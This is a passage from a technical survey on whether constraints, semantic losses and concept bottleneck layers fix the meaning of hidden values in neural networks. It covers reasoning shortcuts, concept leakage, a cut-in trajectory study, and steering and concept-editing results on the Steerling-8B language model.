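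A training program that compares only outputs can't distinguish these two networks. Ordinary random starting weights don't favour any order, and gradient descent treats the three positions alike, so training is equally likely to produce any of the six orders. If the designer chose the names beforehand, all three names will be correct at most one time in six.

### Maps that keep the set in place

The same argument works for any invertible map T that sends C(s) onto itself for every s. Take a network with hidden value v, and build a second one whose hidden value is T(v) and whose later layers first apply T⁻¹. The second network's output is

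d(T⁻¹(T(v))) = d(v),

and its hidden value is always in C(s), because T never leads out of the set.

For the interval from 28 to 34 metres, one such map is 62 − v, which turns 30 into 32. The number named "distance" then falls as the distance grows. For ten numbers that must each lie between −1 and 1, just reordering them and flipping their signs gives 2¹⁰·10!, or about 3.7 billion, different maps.

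T can also distort the values without reordering them. Doubling every score before the softmax squares the weights and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 become about 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02. The largest weight still has the right name, but a designer who reads it as a probability would get 91 per cent instead of 70. The later layers can recover the original weights by taking square roots and rescaling.

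In practice, some of these maps are more likely than others. A neighbouring linear layer can absorb a swap or a reflection into its weights without extra computation. A complicated distortion needs extra computation on both sides of the constrained layer, and training may never produce it.

### Lopsided and moving sets

If the later layers are free, a fixed set with an interior cannot determine what its values stand for, even if the set is lopsided. Suppose "brake" may not exceed 0.2 and "cut in" may not exceed 0.5. Exchanging any two of the three weights would now take some permitted activations out of the set. But the permitted values of "cut in" and "brake" form a rectangle, which has symmetries of its own. The network can store 0.5 minus the cut-in weight and adjust "pass" to keep the sum at 1. Even a shape with no such symmetry has invertible maps that keep its boundary fixed and move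 points inside it.

A set that moves with the input can do better. Return to the interval 6 metres wide that slides along with s, and assume the following:

- The later layers do not receive s, and there is no bypass.
- The network gives exactly the right output, which is different for every distance.
- Each true distance D occurs with every interval that contains it.
- The hidden value changes continuously as the interval slides.

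The hidden value is at most D when the interval ends at D, and at least D when the interval starts at D. Somewhere in between, the hidden value must equal D, so the later layers give the right output for D when they receive D itself. This is true of every distance, so any hidden value other than D would produce the output for some other distance. The hidden value therefore has to be D throughout.

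Here the constraint does fix the meaning, but the meaning comes from whatever supplies s. If a radar supplies s, each interval is a coarse label for the distance. The third assumption also matters a great deal, because if the radar always centres its interval on the true distance, the hidden value can be D + 2 everywhere and still stay in the set.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Fixing the later layers prevents them from undoing a swap. With the coefficients held at 0, 3 and 5, a network that exchanged "pass" and "cut in" would brake at 1.1 m/s² instead of 2.6, and training would correct the error. But the weights 0.48, 0 and 0.52 also give 2.6, so a network that gives "cut in" no weight could fit this scene equally well.

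Researchers have studied this problem most closely in neuro-symbolic predictors. In these, a neural network reads named concepts from an input, such as "pedestrian" and "red light" from a camera image, and fixed logical rules compute the final label from them. The training data usually contain only the labels. Marconato, Teso and Passerini, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), linked wrongly learned concepts to the optima of the training loss, so better optimisation doesn't remove them.

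If c stands for a full list of concept values, such a system gives a label y the probability

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c)·p(c | x),

where the rules supply p(y | c) and the neural network supplies p(c | x). Training maximises the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a p(c | x) that reaches the highest possible log-likelihood on the training set but does not match the true distribution of the concepts.

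Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* when a network can learn the wrong concepts. They assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any function from inputs to concepts. A predictor is then optimal exactly when it gives the right label distribution for every input. If the rules map two different concept distributions to the same label distribution, the network can substitute one for the other and remain optimal. So fixed later layers determine the hidden values only if those layers are one to one on the values that matter.

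Only some of the fixed equations in the previous section pass this test. A deceleration of 84/v determines v, but in the racetrack model many combinations of the four weights put the car in the same place. In the kinematic layer, a moving car's path determines its steering angle, but any steering angle fits a stationary car because every rate of change of position and heading is proportional to speed. A layer can pass the test and still be nearly useless for the purpose, as when an acceleration of 138 m/s² for a tenth of a second barely changed the predicted path.

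#### Adding two digits

The smallest example that Marconato and colleagues give has two training items: a handwritten 4 and 5 labeled 9, and a handwritten 3 and 2 labeled 5. A network reads each image separately, and the later part of the system adds the two readings. The network can match both labels by reading all four digits correctly, but it can also match them by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. There are ten ways to split 9 between two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 sets of readings fit the data, and only one of them is correct.

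In this case more data helps. An extra item with two 4s and the label 8 forces the network to read 4 correctly, and the first item then forces it to read 5 correctly too. But a network that looks at both images together and has separate outputs for the left and right digits could report each digit in the other's output. Even training on all 100 pairs of digits wouldn't rule this out, because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. Building the network to read each image separately prevents the swap.

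The driving example has the same symmetry. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that mistakes each for the other still stops at all the right times, even if the training data cover every combination. Marconato and colleagues describe an ambulance that reuses the network's concepts under rules that allow crossing a red light in an emergency, and so drives on when there are pedestrians on the road.

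They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if one only wants accurate outputs that obey the rules. But shortcuts undermine explanations, reuse under new rules, and proofs stated in terms of the concepts. For example, a verifier could correctly prove that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" value is on, but the proof would not guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians.

The problem remains when the rules are a penalty in training instead of a fixed layer. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts arise whenever the correct label follows from wrong concepts, and that softened versions of the rules usually keep the same optima.

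### When only one reading fits

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) turn the question into a counting problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They list every way of assigning concepts to a network's outputs and keep the assignments that satisfy all the rules. If only the intended assignment is left, there are no reasoning shortcuts.

In one of their examples, a network reads images of the digits 0 to 3. The rules require its readings of the 0 and the 3 to sum to 3, and its readings of the 1 and the 2 to do the same. Even if all four readings must be different, the network can read the 0 as any of the four digits, which determines its reading of the 3, and can assign the remaining two digits to the 1 and the 2 in either order. Eight assignments therefore satisfy the rules, and seven of them are shortcuts.

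One way to check for shortcuts is to swap two concepts in the intended assignment and see whether a rule breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that if there are no shortcuts, every such swap breaks a rule. But shortcuts can exist even when every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three outputs should read 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each reading to be one more than the previous one, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but the outputs can also read 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 without breaking any.

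Rules that treat the concepts less evenly can leave a single assignment. In a task with the digits 0 to 4, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network reads 0 and 1. If it read 2 as 3, it would also have to read 4 as 3. If it read 2 as 4, it would have to read 3 as 1. Requiring the network to read each digit differently rules out both cases.

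When several assignments remain, labels for some of the concepts can rule out the wrong ones. With k shortcuts and r possible concept values, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. The example with eight assignments needs at least two labels, and two are enough. Labeling the 0 leaves two assignments, and then labeling the 1 leaves only the correct one.

Takemura and colleagues counted shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000. They then added correct readings one at a time until no shortcut was left. In the last column, readings may repeat.

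| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, repeated readings allowed | Shortcuts, all readings different | Correct readings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic, reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | about 7, in 80% of runs |
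| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | none sufficed |

The digit tasks need very few correct readings, but in BDD-OIA the program added as many as there are outputs, so the labels alone determine what the outputs stand for. The program doesn't look for the smallest sufficient number, so fewer might be enough. For the visual-logic and driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues derived the rules from only two to eight made-up examples each, and a full training set would probably exclude many of these shortcuts. A "correct reading" here settles what an output stands for in general, which in practice would take several labelled images.

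These figures count the shortcuts that exist, not how often trained networks learn them. Marconato and colleagues say this frequency is hard to estimate for real applications, though they cite nine papers in which standard training produced shortcuts. They attribute the problem to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the loss, and the functions that the network can represent. Their overview describes about a dozen remedies, but finding an effective one that doesn't need many concept labels remains an open problem.

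### Tying a hidden code to the output

A designer who has no labels for the hidden values can sometimes tie them to a property of the output that a program can check. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, do this with a penalty called the semantic loss. For a logical rule α and a network that gives a probability to every possible output, the penalty is

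−log(total probability of the outputs that satisfy α).

It is zero only if the network never produces an output that violates α, so this is a soft constraint.

On its own, such a penalty can lead to another kind of shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes networks that satisfy a rule under an unintended interpretation from networks that satisfy it trivially. For example, a network can obey "if P then Q" by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to generate Super Mario Bros. levels under a rule that every pipe must have the right parts in the right places. With a large penalty, the network tended to generate levels without pipes. They solved this by adding the penalty only once the network produced sensible levels, and then increasing it gradually. The share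 of valid levels rose from 47.6 to 83.2 per cent, and the average number of pipe tiles fell from 7.8 to 6.4.

To give hidden codes a meaning, they add k extra inputs c₁ to c_k to the generator, each either 0 or 1, and use the rule

(c₁ ↔ α₁) and (c₂ ↔ α₂) and … and (c_k ↔ α_k).

The double arrow means that code cᵢ is 1 exactly when the output has property αᵢ. Suppose the codes are 1 and 0, and the output has the first property with probability 0.9 and the second, independently, with probability 0.2. The rule holds with probability 0.9·0.8 = 0.72, and the penalty is 0.33. If the network swapped the codes, the rule would hold with probability 0.1·0.2 = 0.02, and the penalty would be 3.9. This swap, which added no penalty at the start of this section, now raises it because the loss pairs each code with its own property.

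Ahmed and colleagues tried this on a network that generates molecules, with one code for each of four types of atom. Compared with published results for the same network without the codes, the diversity score rose from 91.0 to 98.8 and the drug-likeness score from 47.0 to 51.8, while the share of valid molecules fell slightly, from 97.4 to 96.6 per cent. The codes also allowed them to train for longer, which may explain part of the improvement. These scores measure the quality of the molecules, not how often a code matched the atoms present, which a designer relying on the codes would need to know.

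In this experiment the codes were inputs, but the same loss could apply to values that the earlier layers compute, as long as the property is visible in the output. For example, you can see whether a molecule contains fluorine or whether a predicted path crosses a lane marking, but you can't see from a single braking force that the other driver is about to cut in. Even a perfect match only connects the code to the network's own output, so if the network predicts the wrong path, the code will agree with that path.

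### The cut-in study

The "cut-in" and "passing" paths in Brosowsky's model of the car in the neighbouring lane are named components that can be checked in this way. Both are final outputs, so the study doesn't test a hidden layer, but it measures how much a constraint adds when labels are also available.

The data came from 19,885 kilometres of test drives in ten European countries, including 11,905 kilometres on highways. A program searched the recordings for cut-ins and found 1,856, and Brosowsky added an equal number of passing cars. The program labelled the 2,598 training scenes automatically, and people checked the 557 validation and 557 test scenes. The model is a recurrent network that receives between half a second and 6 seconds of measurements, including the positions of nearby cars and the shape of the lane. Each predicted path has 30 points over the next 3 seconds.

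The two paths get their names from the training labels. If the car in a training example cut in, the program compares its true path only with the "cut-in" path, so a network that swapped the two would have a large error. There is no true path to compare with the other one, because nobody knows where that car would have gone if it had stayed in its lane. The constraints are meant to keep the two paths from becoming the same.

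The hard constraint sets a minimum sideways gap between the paths, not a minimum movement of either. At point l of 30, the sideways position of the cut-in path is

passing position ± [0.7·(l/30)² + exp(z_l)],

where the sign depends on which side the car is on, and z_l is a number that the network is free to choose. The exponential is always positive, so the gap at the last point always exceeds 0.7 metres. The soft constraint adds a penalty equal to the difference between the average gap and 0.75 metres.

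| Version | Gap at last point (m) | Average gap (m) | Mean squared position error (m²) | Cut-ins detected | Average warning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.33 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 4.62 ± 0.10 | 95.3% | 2.70 |
| Hard constraint | 1.41 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 4.56 ± 0.19 | 95.5% | 2.77 |
| Soft constraint | 1.34 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 4.92 ± 0.27 | 95.8% | 2.74 |
| No constraint, shorter cut-in labels | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 4.81 ± 0.32 | 96.9% | 2.44 |
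| Single path, no names | – | – | 4.66 ± 0.28 | – | – |

The figures are averages over five training runs with different starting weights, and the ± values are standard deviations. Brosowsky set each detector's threshold so that at least 94 per cent of its alarms were correct. A simple rule that raises an alarm when the car's centre comes within 0.2 metres of the lane marking detected 68.7 per cent of cut-ins, with an average warning time of 1 second.

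Using two named paths instead of one did not reduce accuracy, and neither did the hard constraint, which takes only one exponential per point to compute. But the gap at the last point was already nearly twice the required minimum without the hard constraint, so little needed correcting, and adding the constraint widened the gap by not much more than the variation between trainings. With the soft constraint, the average gap fell short of its target of 0.75 metres. The position error was also higher, which Brosowsky attributes to the trade-off that the penalty introduces, but this difference is about as large as the variation between trainings.

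A larger gap is weak evidence that the model has learned what the two names mean, though Brosowsky takes it as a sign of this. A model could nearly satisfy the constraint with a "passing" path that veers 0.7 metres away from the observer's lane and a "cut-in" path that goes straight ahead, and a slightly larger gap would satisfy it fully. Counting how often the "cut-in" path crosses the lane marking would be a more direct test.

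A hard-constrained model can satisfy its constraint even when its hidden values don't stand for what they were meant to. The single curve described at the start was one case of this. Over the whole test set, removing the lane-shape measurements from the model's input reduced the share of cut-ins detected from 95.5 to 73.9 per cent and raised the average sideways error from 0.36 to 0.48 metres, although the constraint still held in every prediction.

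Suppose the two paths were hidden values that later layers turned into a braking force. The paths would have no labels, so only the minimum gap would define them. That constraint would prevent the network from simply swapping the paths, because the "cut-in" path must always be the one nearer to the observer's lane. But the network could swap the paths and also mirror them left to right, or it could shift both of them 5 metres to one side. Both changes preserve the gap, and the later layers can undo them.

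## Do layers of named concepts control the output in practice?

The most direct way to set what hidden values mean is to label them as well as the outputs. In a concept bottleneck model, one hidden layer holds a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and the later layers compute the output from these scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary networks by resizing a hidden layer to one component per concept and adding an error term that compares each component with a concept label.

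If a sigmoid produces the scores, they always lie between 0 and 1, which is a hard constraint. Training adds only a soft constraint that each score should match its concept. It pushes the "bone spur" score towards 1 for X-rays that a radiologist labelled as showing a bone spur, but the score can still be wrong for a new X-ray.

### Training with concept labels

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the earlier layers h and the later layers d:

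- Independent training fits h to the concept labels and, separately, trains d to compute the output from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the network is in use.
- Sequential training fits h first and then trains d on the values that h produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

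| Training | Knees: error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Concept labels, but no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The knee errors are root-mean-square errors. Koh and colleagues trained probes to predict the attributes from the activations of the network without concept labels, and the probes made nearly three times as many mistakes as the concept layers.

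The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee X-rays, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of them matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. On the birds, the bottleneck raised error by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The last row shows that the concept labels did not cause this increase, since the network that predicted the concepts as a side task had the lowest bird error of all. But changing that network's predicted concepts does not change its output, because the output doesn't depend on them.

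Concept layers also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, and the jointly trained concept model in 48.2 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

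### Correcting a concept by hand

If the output depends only on the concepts, a person who spots a wrong one can overwrite it and let the later layers recompute the output. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

This grading task is a favourable case for control, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The bird results are also optimistic, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attribute list. A "correction" therefore supplies the typical attributes of the right species. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several randomly chosen groups of attributes.

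The training method affected how well corrections worked, even among models with similar accuracy. Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly the least accurate of the three, but it was the most accurate when all ten predicted knee concepts were replaced with the true ones. Its later layers had been trained on true concepts, which are what a correction supplies. A joint model with λ reduced to 0.01 predicted grades well, but from values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing those values with the true concepts slightly increased its error.

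Correcting concepts in the bird task posed a practical problem because the later layers of the sequential and joint models received logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid would turn into scores between 0 and 1. No logit value means "certainly yes", so Koh and colleagues set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its values in training for a yes and to the 5th for a no. Corrections worked better when they trained a joint model whose later layers received the scores instead, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

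A busy expert can correct only a few concepts, so it helps to know which ones matter. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a small set of decision trees to imitate the later layers, using yes-or-no versions of the concepts. The trees show which combinations of concepts drive a prediction, and so which to check first. On four data sets, correcting a few concepts chosen this way significantly improved accuracy.

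A bottleneck can also consist of words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier receives only a written caption of the image. For the 20 classes it most often got wrong, adding one concept typical of the true class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on a collection of flower photographs. The output therefore responds to the caption, but whoever picks the concept must already know the right answer.

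### How a score of 0.71 can encode a species

Suppose two bird species, A and B, have the same value for every named attribute, including black wings. From the true attributes alone, nobody could do better than guess between them. But the earlier layers see the photograph, and they can give "black wings" a score of 0.70 for species A and 0.71 for species B. The later layers then compute

probability of B = sig(1000·(score − 0.705)),

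which is 0.7 per cent for a score of 0.70 and 99.3 per cent for 0.71. The model tells the species apart almost perfectly, and anyone who inspects the concept layer finds the correct statement that both birds probably have black wings.

Joint training rewards this leakage. Guessing between the species gives a logarithmic error of 0.693 per photograph, and using the code reduces it to 0.007. Scoring species A at 0.70 instead of 0.71 raises the average concept error by about 0.007. With λ = 1, the drop in species error is therefore about a hundred times the rise in concept error. A larger λ doesn't reliably stop the leakage, because the later layers can multiply a smaller gap between the scores by a larger number.

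Now a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the score to 1. The formula then predicts species B with near certainty for every bird, so if the two species are equally common, accuracy falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for corrections that make real models worse. The person supplies exactly the intended information but erases the other information the score carried.

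Sequential training can leak too. If the wings of species A look slightly duller, its concept scores will differ a little, even though the layers that produce them weren't trained on the output. The later layers can learn to use that difference. Under independent training they can't, because they receive only zeros and ones during training.

Several groups demonstrated leakage in 2021 and 2022. Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a score. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), they showed that soft scores let the later layers use information about other concepts or the task itself. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* credits Mahinpei, Havasi and their co-authors, among others, with finding that concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. It also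 cites Mahinpei and colleagues on predictions that use irrelevant concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that joint training caused significant leakage even when researchers had removed the correlations between concepts.

### Measuring leakage

One measure compares the model with the best possible predictor that receives the true concepts:

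Λ = the larger of 0 and (model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts).

For the two species, this is about 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. If Λ is positive, information must be reaching the output by some route other than the concepts' intended meaning. But Λ can be 0 even when a model leaks information this way. In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, every species has a fixed attribute list. If no two lists are the same, the true attributes identify the species with certainty, so the best accuracy is 100 per cent and Λ is 0 for every model, however much it leaks.

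*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines leakage for each concept separately, in terms of mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score leaks about the task if

I(score; output label) > I(true concept; output label).

In the example, the true value of "black wings" is the same for both species, so it carries 0 bits of information about which one is in the picture, while the score carries 1 bit. This measure still works for fixed attribute lists, because a yes-or-no attribute can carry at most 1 bit, while a finely graded score can carry more. The same paper uses the term "inter-concept leakage" for cases where the score for one concept carries extra information about another, for example when the wing-colour score also encodes the shape of the beak.

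### What the remedies cost

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on destroys the code in the example, since 0.70 and 0.71 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues introduced models that do this in 2022, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding lowers accuracy when the named concepts are incomplete, so the model in the example can again only guess between A and B.

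Binary concepts do not rule out leakage. Like a codebook, they allow a finite number of outputs, but 112 binary attributes have 2¹¹² possible patterns, far more than needed to encode 200 species. A network could signal a particular species by getting an irrelevant attribute wrong, though people could at least count this as a concept error. In the concept models of Koh and colleagues, three or four of the 112 attributes were wrong for the average bird. Most of these were probably ordinary mistakes, but there were enough of them that some could have encoded the species.

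Concept embedding models, also from 2022, represent each concept by a whole vector instead of one number. This recovers accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that these vectors tend to leak more information.

Another option is to give the missing information its own path to the output. Koh and colleagues call this path a side channel and point out that it can weaken the effect of correcting a concept. Suppose a network grades a knee as 2·(bone spur score) + g(x), where x is the X-ray and g has also learned to add 1 when there is a spur. If a doctor changes the score from 1 to 0, the grade falls by 2 instead of 3, because g still adds 1 for the spur in the X-ray.

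The survey describes a related proposal by Sawada and Nakamura. They argued that concepts leak because the concept layer is too small to hold what the task needs, so they added components without names or labels. In the bird example, an unnamed component could carry the difference between A and B, so "black wings" would no longer need to, and the birdwatcher's correction would be harmless. But an unnamed component can also learn to encode black wings, which would weaken corrections as a side channel does.

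### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used unnamed concepts on a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or word pieces). Its concept layer has 33,732 named and 101,196 unnamed concepts, and sits between the last transformer layer and the final linear layer, which scores every possible token.

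Each concept i has a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. If v is the activation that enters the concept layer, the layer computes

- named part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, summed over the named concepts
- unnamed part = the same kind of sum over the unnamed concepts
- residual = v − named part − unnamed part

and passes on the sum of all three. When the model is in use, that sum is simply v. The layer splits the activation into parts but does not restrict it, so the admissible set is the whole space. The split still has a use. Since the final layer is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of what the three parts contribute, and a person can see how much each named concept added.

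An edit to a concept score changes the layer's output only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputed the residual after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change and the layer would still output v.

Madsen and colleagues also tested a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, without the residual. All information in that model has to pass through the concepts, which are still mostly unnamed. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, accuracy dropped from 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance, and the researchers kept the residual.

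#### How much the named concepts carry

To check that predictions do not depend mainly on the residual, Madsen and colleagues calculate

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where each term is a part's contribution to a token's score. The average was 0.876 for the main model and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. This shows that the residual is small, but not that the named concepts matter. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 3.4 and the residual 0.6, the fraction is 0.88. Swap the first two numbers and it is still 0.88. In the first case, switching off every named concept would lower the token's score from 5 to 4, and in the second from 5 to 1.6. There are three unnamed concepts for every named one, and training explicitly fits the unnamed part to whatever the labelled concepts leave over.

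A language model tagged millions of text passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a language model named each concept. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words typical of that concept's passages. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. This result supports the automatic names, but the test didn't cover the scores that the trained model computes.

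The labels are also coarse. Each one says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, typically of about 150 tokens, but not where. Training therefore combines the token scores into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T),

where k₁ to k_T are now one concept's scores at T tokens. Twenty tokens with a score of 0.05 each give 0.64, so the model can report that a concept is probably present in a passage without pointing to any word.

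Madsen and colleagues took several steps to reduce leakage. During training they often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so that the final layer would learn to use the intended values. They also penalised correlation between the named and unnamed parts. To check the names, they had another language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector promotes most.

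In the 1.5-billion-weight model, this rating rose to about 3.7 when labelled concepts replaced the predictions at least half the time. It stopped rising near 2.6 when the replacement was gradually reduced to zero. Both versions predicted text equally well, so, as with the swapped concepts in the previous section, one could not tell from the quality of the output whether the names were right.

#### Does changing a concept change the text?

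Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations of several transformer layers before the concept layer. They tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared, and again from 0 to 2 on how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
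|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, vector added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, vector added | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering works on average, since the concepts almost never appear without it. But after the main training, about a third of the concepts failed to activate however strongly Madsen and colleagues added their vectors. They attributed this to the model not having been trained with such additions, and included some in the further training, with a loss that rewarded the model for activating the right concept and choosing matching words. The control in the last row therefore comes partly from this training, not just from having a concept layer. Even then, the combined score was no better than the score from describing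 the concept in the prompt before the further training.

The added vector also passes through the remaining transformer layers, where it can change the unnamed concepts and the residual, so the results do not isolate the effect of the named scores. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly in *Interpretability without actionability* by overwriting the scores.

Basu and colleagues gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of the hazards. For each case, they picked the 20 named concepts whose scores differed most between detected and missed hazards of that kind, changed those scores and let the model answer again. The results below are for the 132 hazards that a physician wrote, of which the model at first detected 47 and missed 85.

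| Change to the concept scores | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| 20 hazard concepts raised to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The edits changed many answers, but not in the intended direction. Turning the hazard concepts down corrected about as many cases as turning them up, and editing random concepts corrected at least as many as either. The scores evidently affect the output, but a person could not use them to control it.

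This result comes from one task, on which the model was already weak. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8 per cent are, and the rest range from algebra to tone of voice. The library may lack a concept for "this patient needs urgent help". They also chose concepts by statistical association, whereas a doctor might have chosen them by name. Still, a method meant to give control through named concepts should beat random choices of concept, and here it didn't. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work by Shin and others that suggests a reason, which is that corrections may not reach the output when few concepts are active or when the model has learned to send information along other paths.

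#### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent over seven standard tests, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer shifts the rate of improvement by a small, fixed amount and that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale. This is less surprising given that the layer passes on everything it receives. Only the version without a residual constrained the activation, and it performed clearly worse.

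#### Codebooks and other discrete layers

*Codebook Features* (2023) makes the hidden layers of language models discrete, like the codebooks described earlier. Each hidden state is the sum of a few vectors, called codes, chosen from a large list. The codes have no names at first, so researchers look for ones that respond to a particular topic and then switch them on to move the generated text towards it. The experiments used one algorithmic and two natural-language data sets, and topic was the only property of the text that the researchers tried to control.

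*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a steering test for a model with 1.3 billion weights. The test uses 100 broad concepts, such as "religion" and "war", because models of this size tend to have broader features than the concepts in databases built for larger models. For each concept, it varies the steering strength and plots the concept's presence against the fluency of the text. This is more informative than a single combined score, since almost any method can force a topic into the text if fluency doesn't matter.

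### Is leakage fatal?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that training on concept labels makes a component contain all the information about its concept (sufficiency), but does not require it to contain nothing else (minimality). A bottleneck needs both. On this view, high concept accuracy is not evidence of control, and we should expect the joint knee model to get worse when given the true concepts, as it did.

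A more hopeful interpretation is that leakage is a matter of degree, so designers can measure and reduce it. Independent training and binary concepts remove the easiest ways to encode extra information in the concepts, though they are known to reduce accuracy. In the knee and bird experiments, correcting the concepts substantially improved most of the models, even though nothing prevented leakage in the sequential and joint ones.

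Limiting the slope of the later layers should also help. The code in the bird example needs a slope of 1,000. With a slope of at most 5, the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 could move the probability of species B only from about 49.4 to 50.6 per cent. The network could still use a wider gap, such as between 0.6 and 0.9, or spread the code over many concepts, but a wide gap is easier to notice.

Leakage also doesn't invalidate proofs about how the output depends on the concept scores. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed building named concepts into the networks of self-driving cars so that engineers could verify rules about them. A proof that the car brakes whenever the "pedestrian" score exceeds 0.5 holds for both 0.70 and 0.71, whatever else those numbers encode. As with reasoning shortcuts,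 though, it doesn't guarantee that the car brakes for actual pedestrians. Schwalbe and Schels tested only whether they could detect such concepts, using the digits on speed-limit signs, and did not try to enforce them.

On either reading, if the true concepts do not determine the right output, any accuracy beyond what they allow has to come from other information, through leakage, a side channel or unnamed components. The knee concepts largely define the grade, so a model can be accurate and still respond properly to corrections. But no list of 33,732 topics determines the next word of a text, so an accurate language model has to get much of its information from elsewhere.

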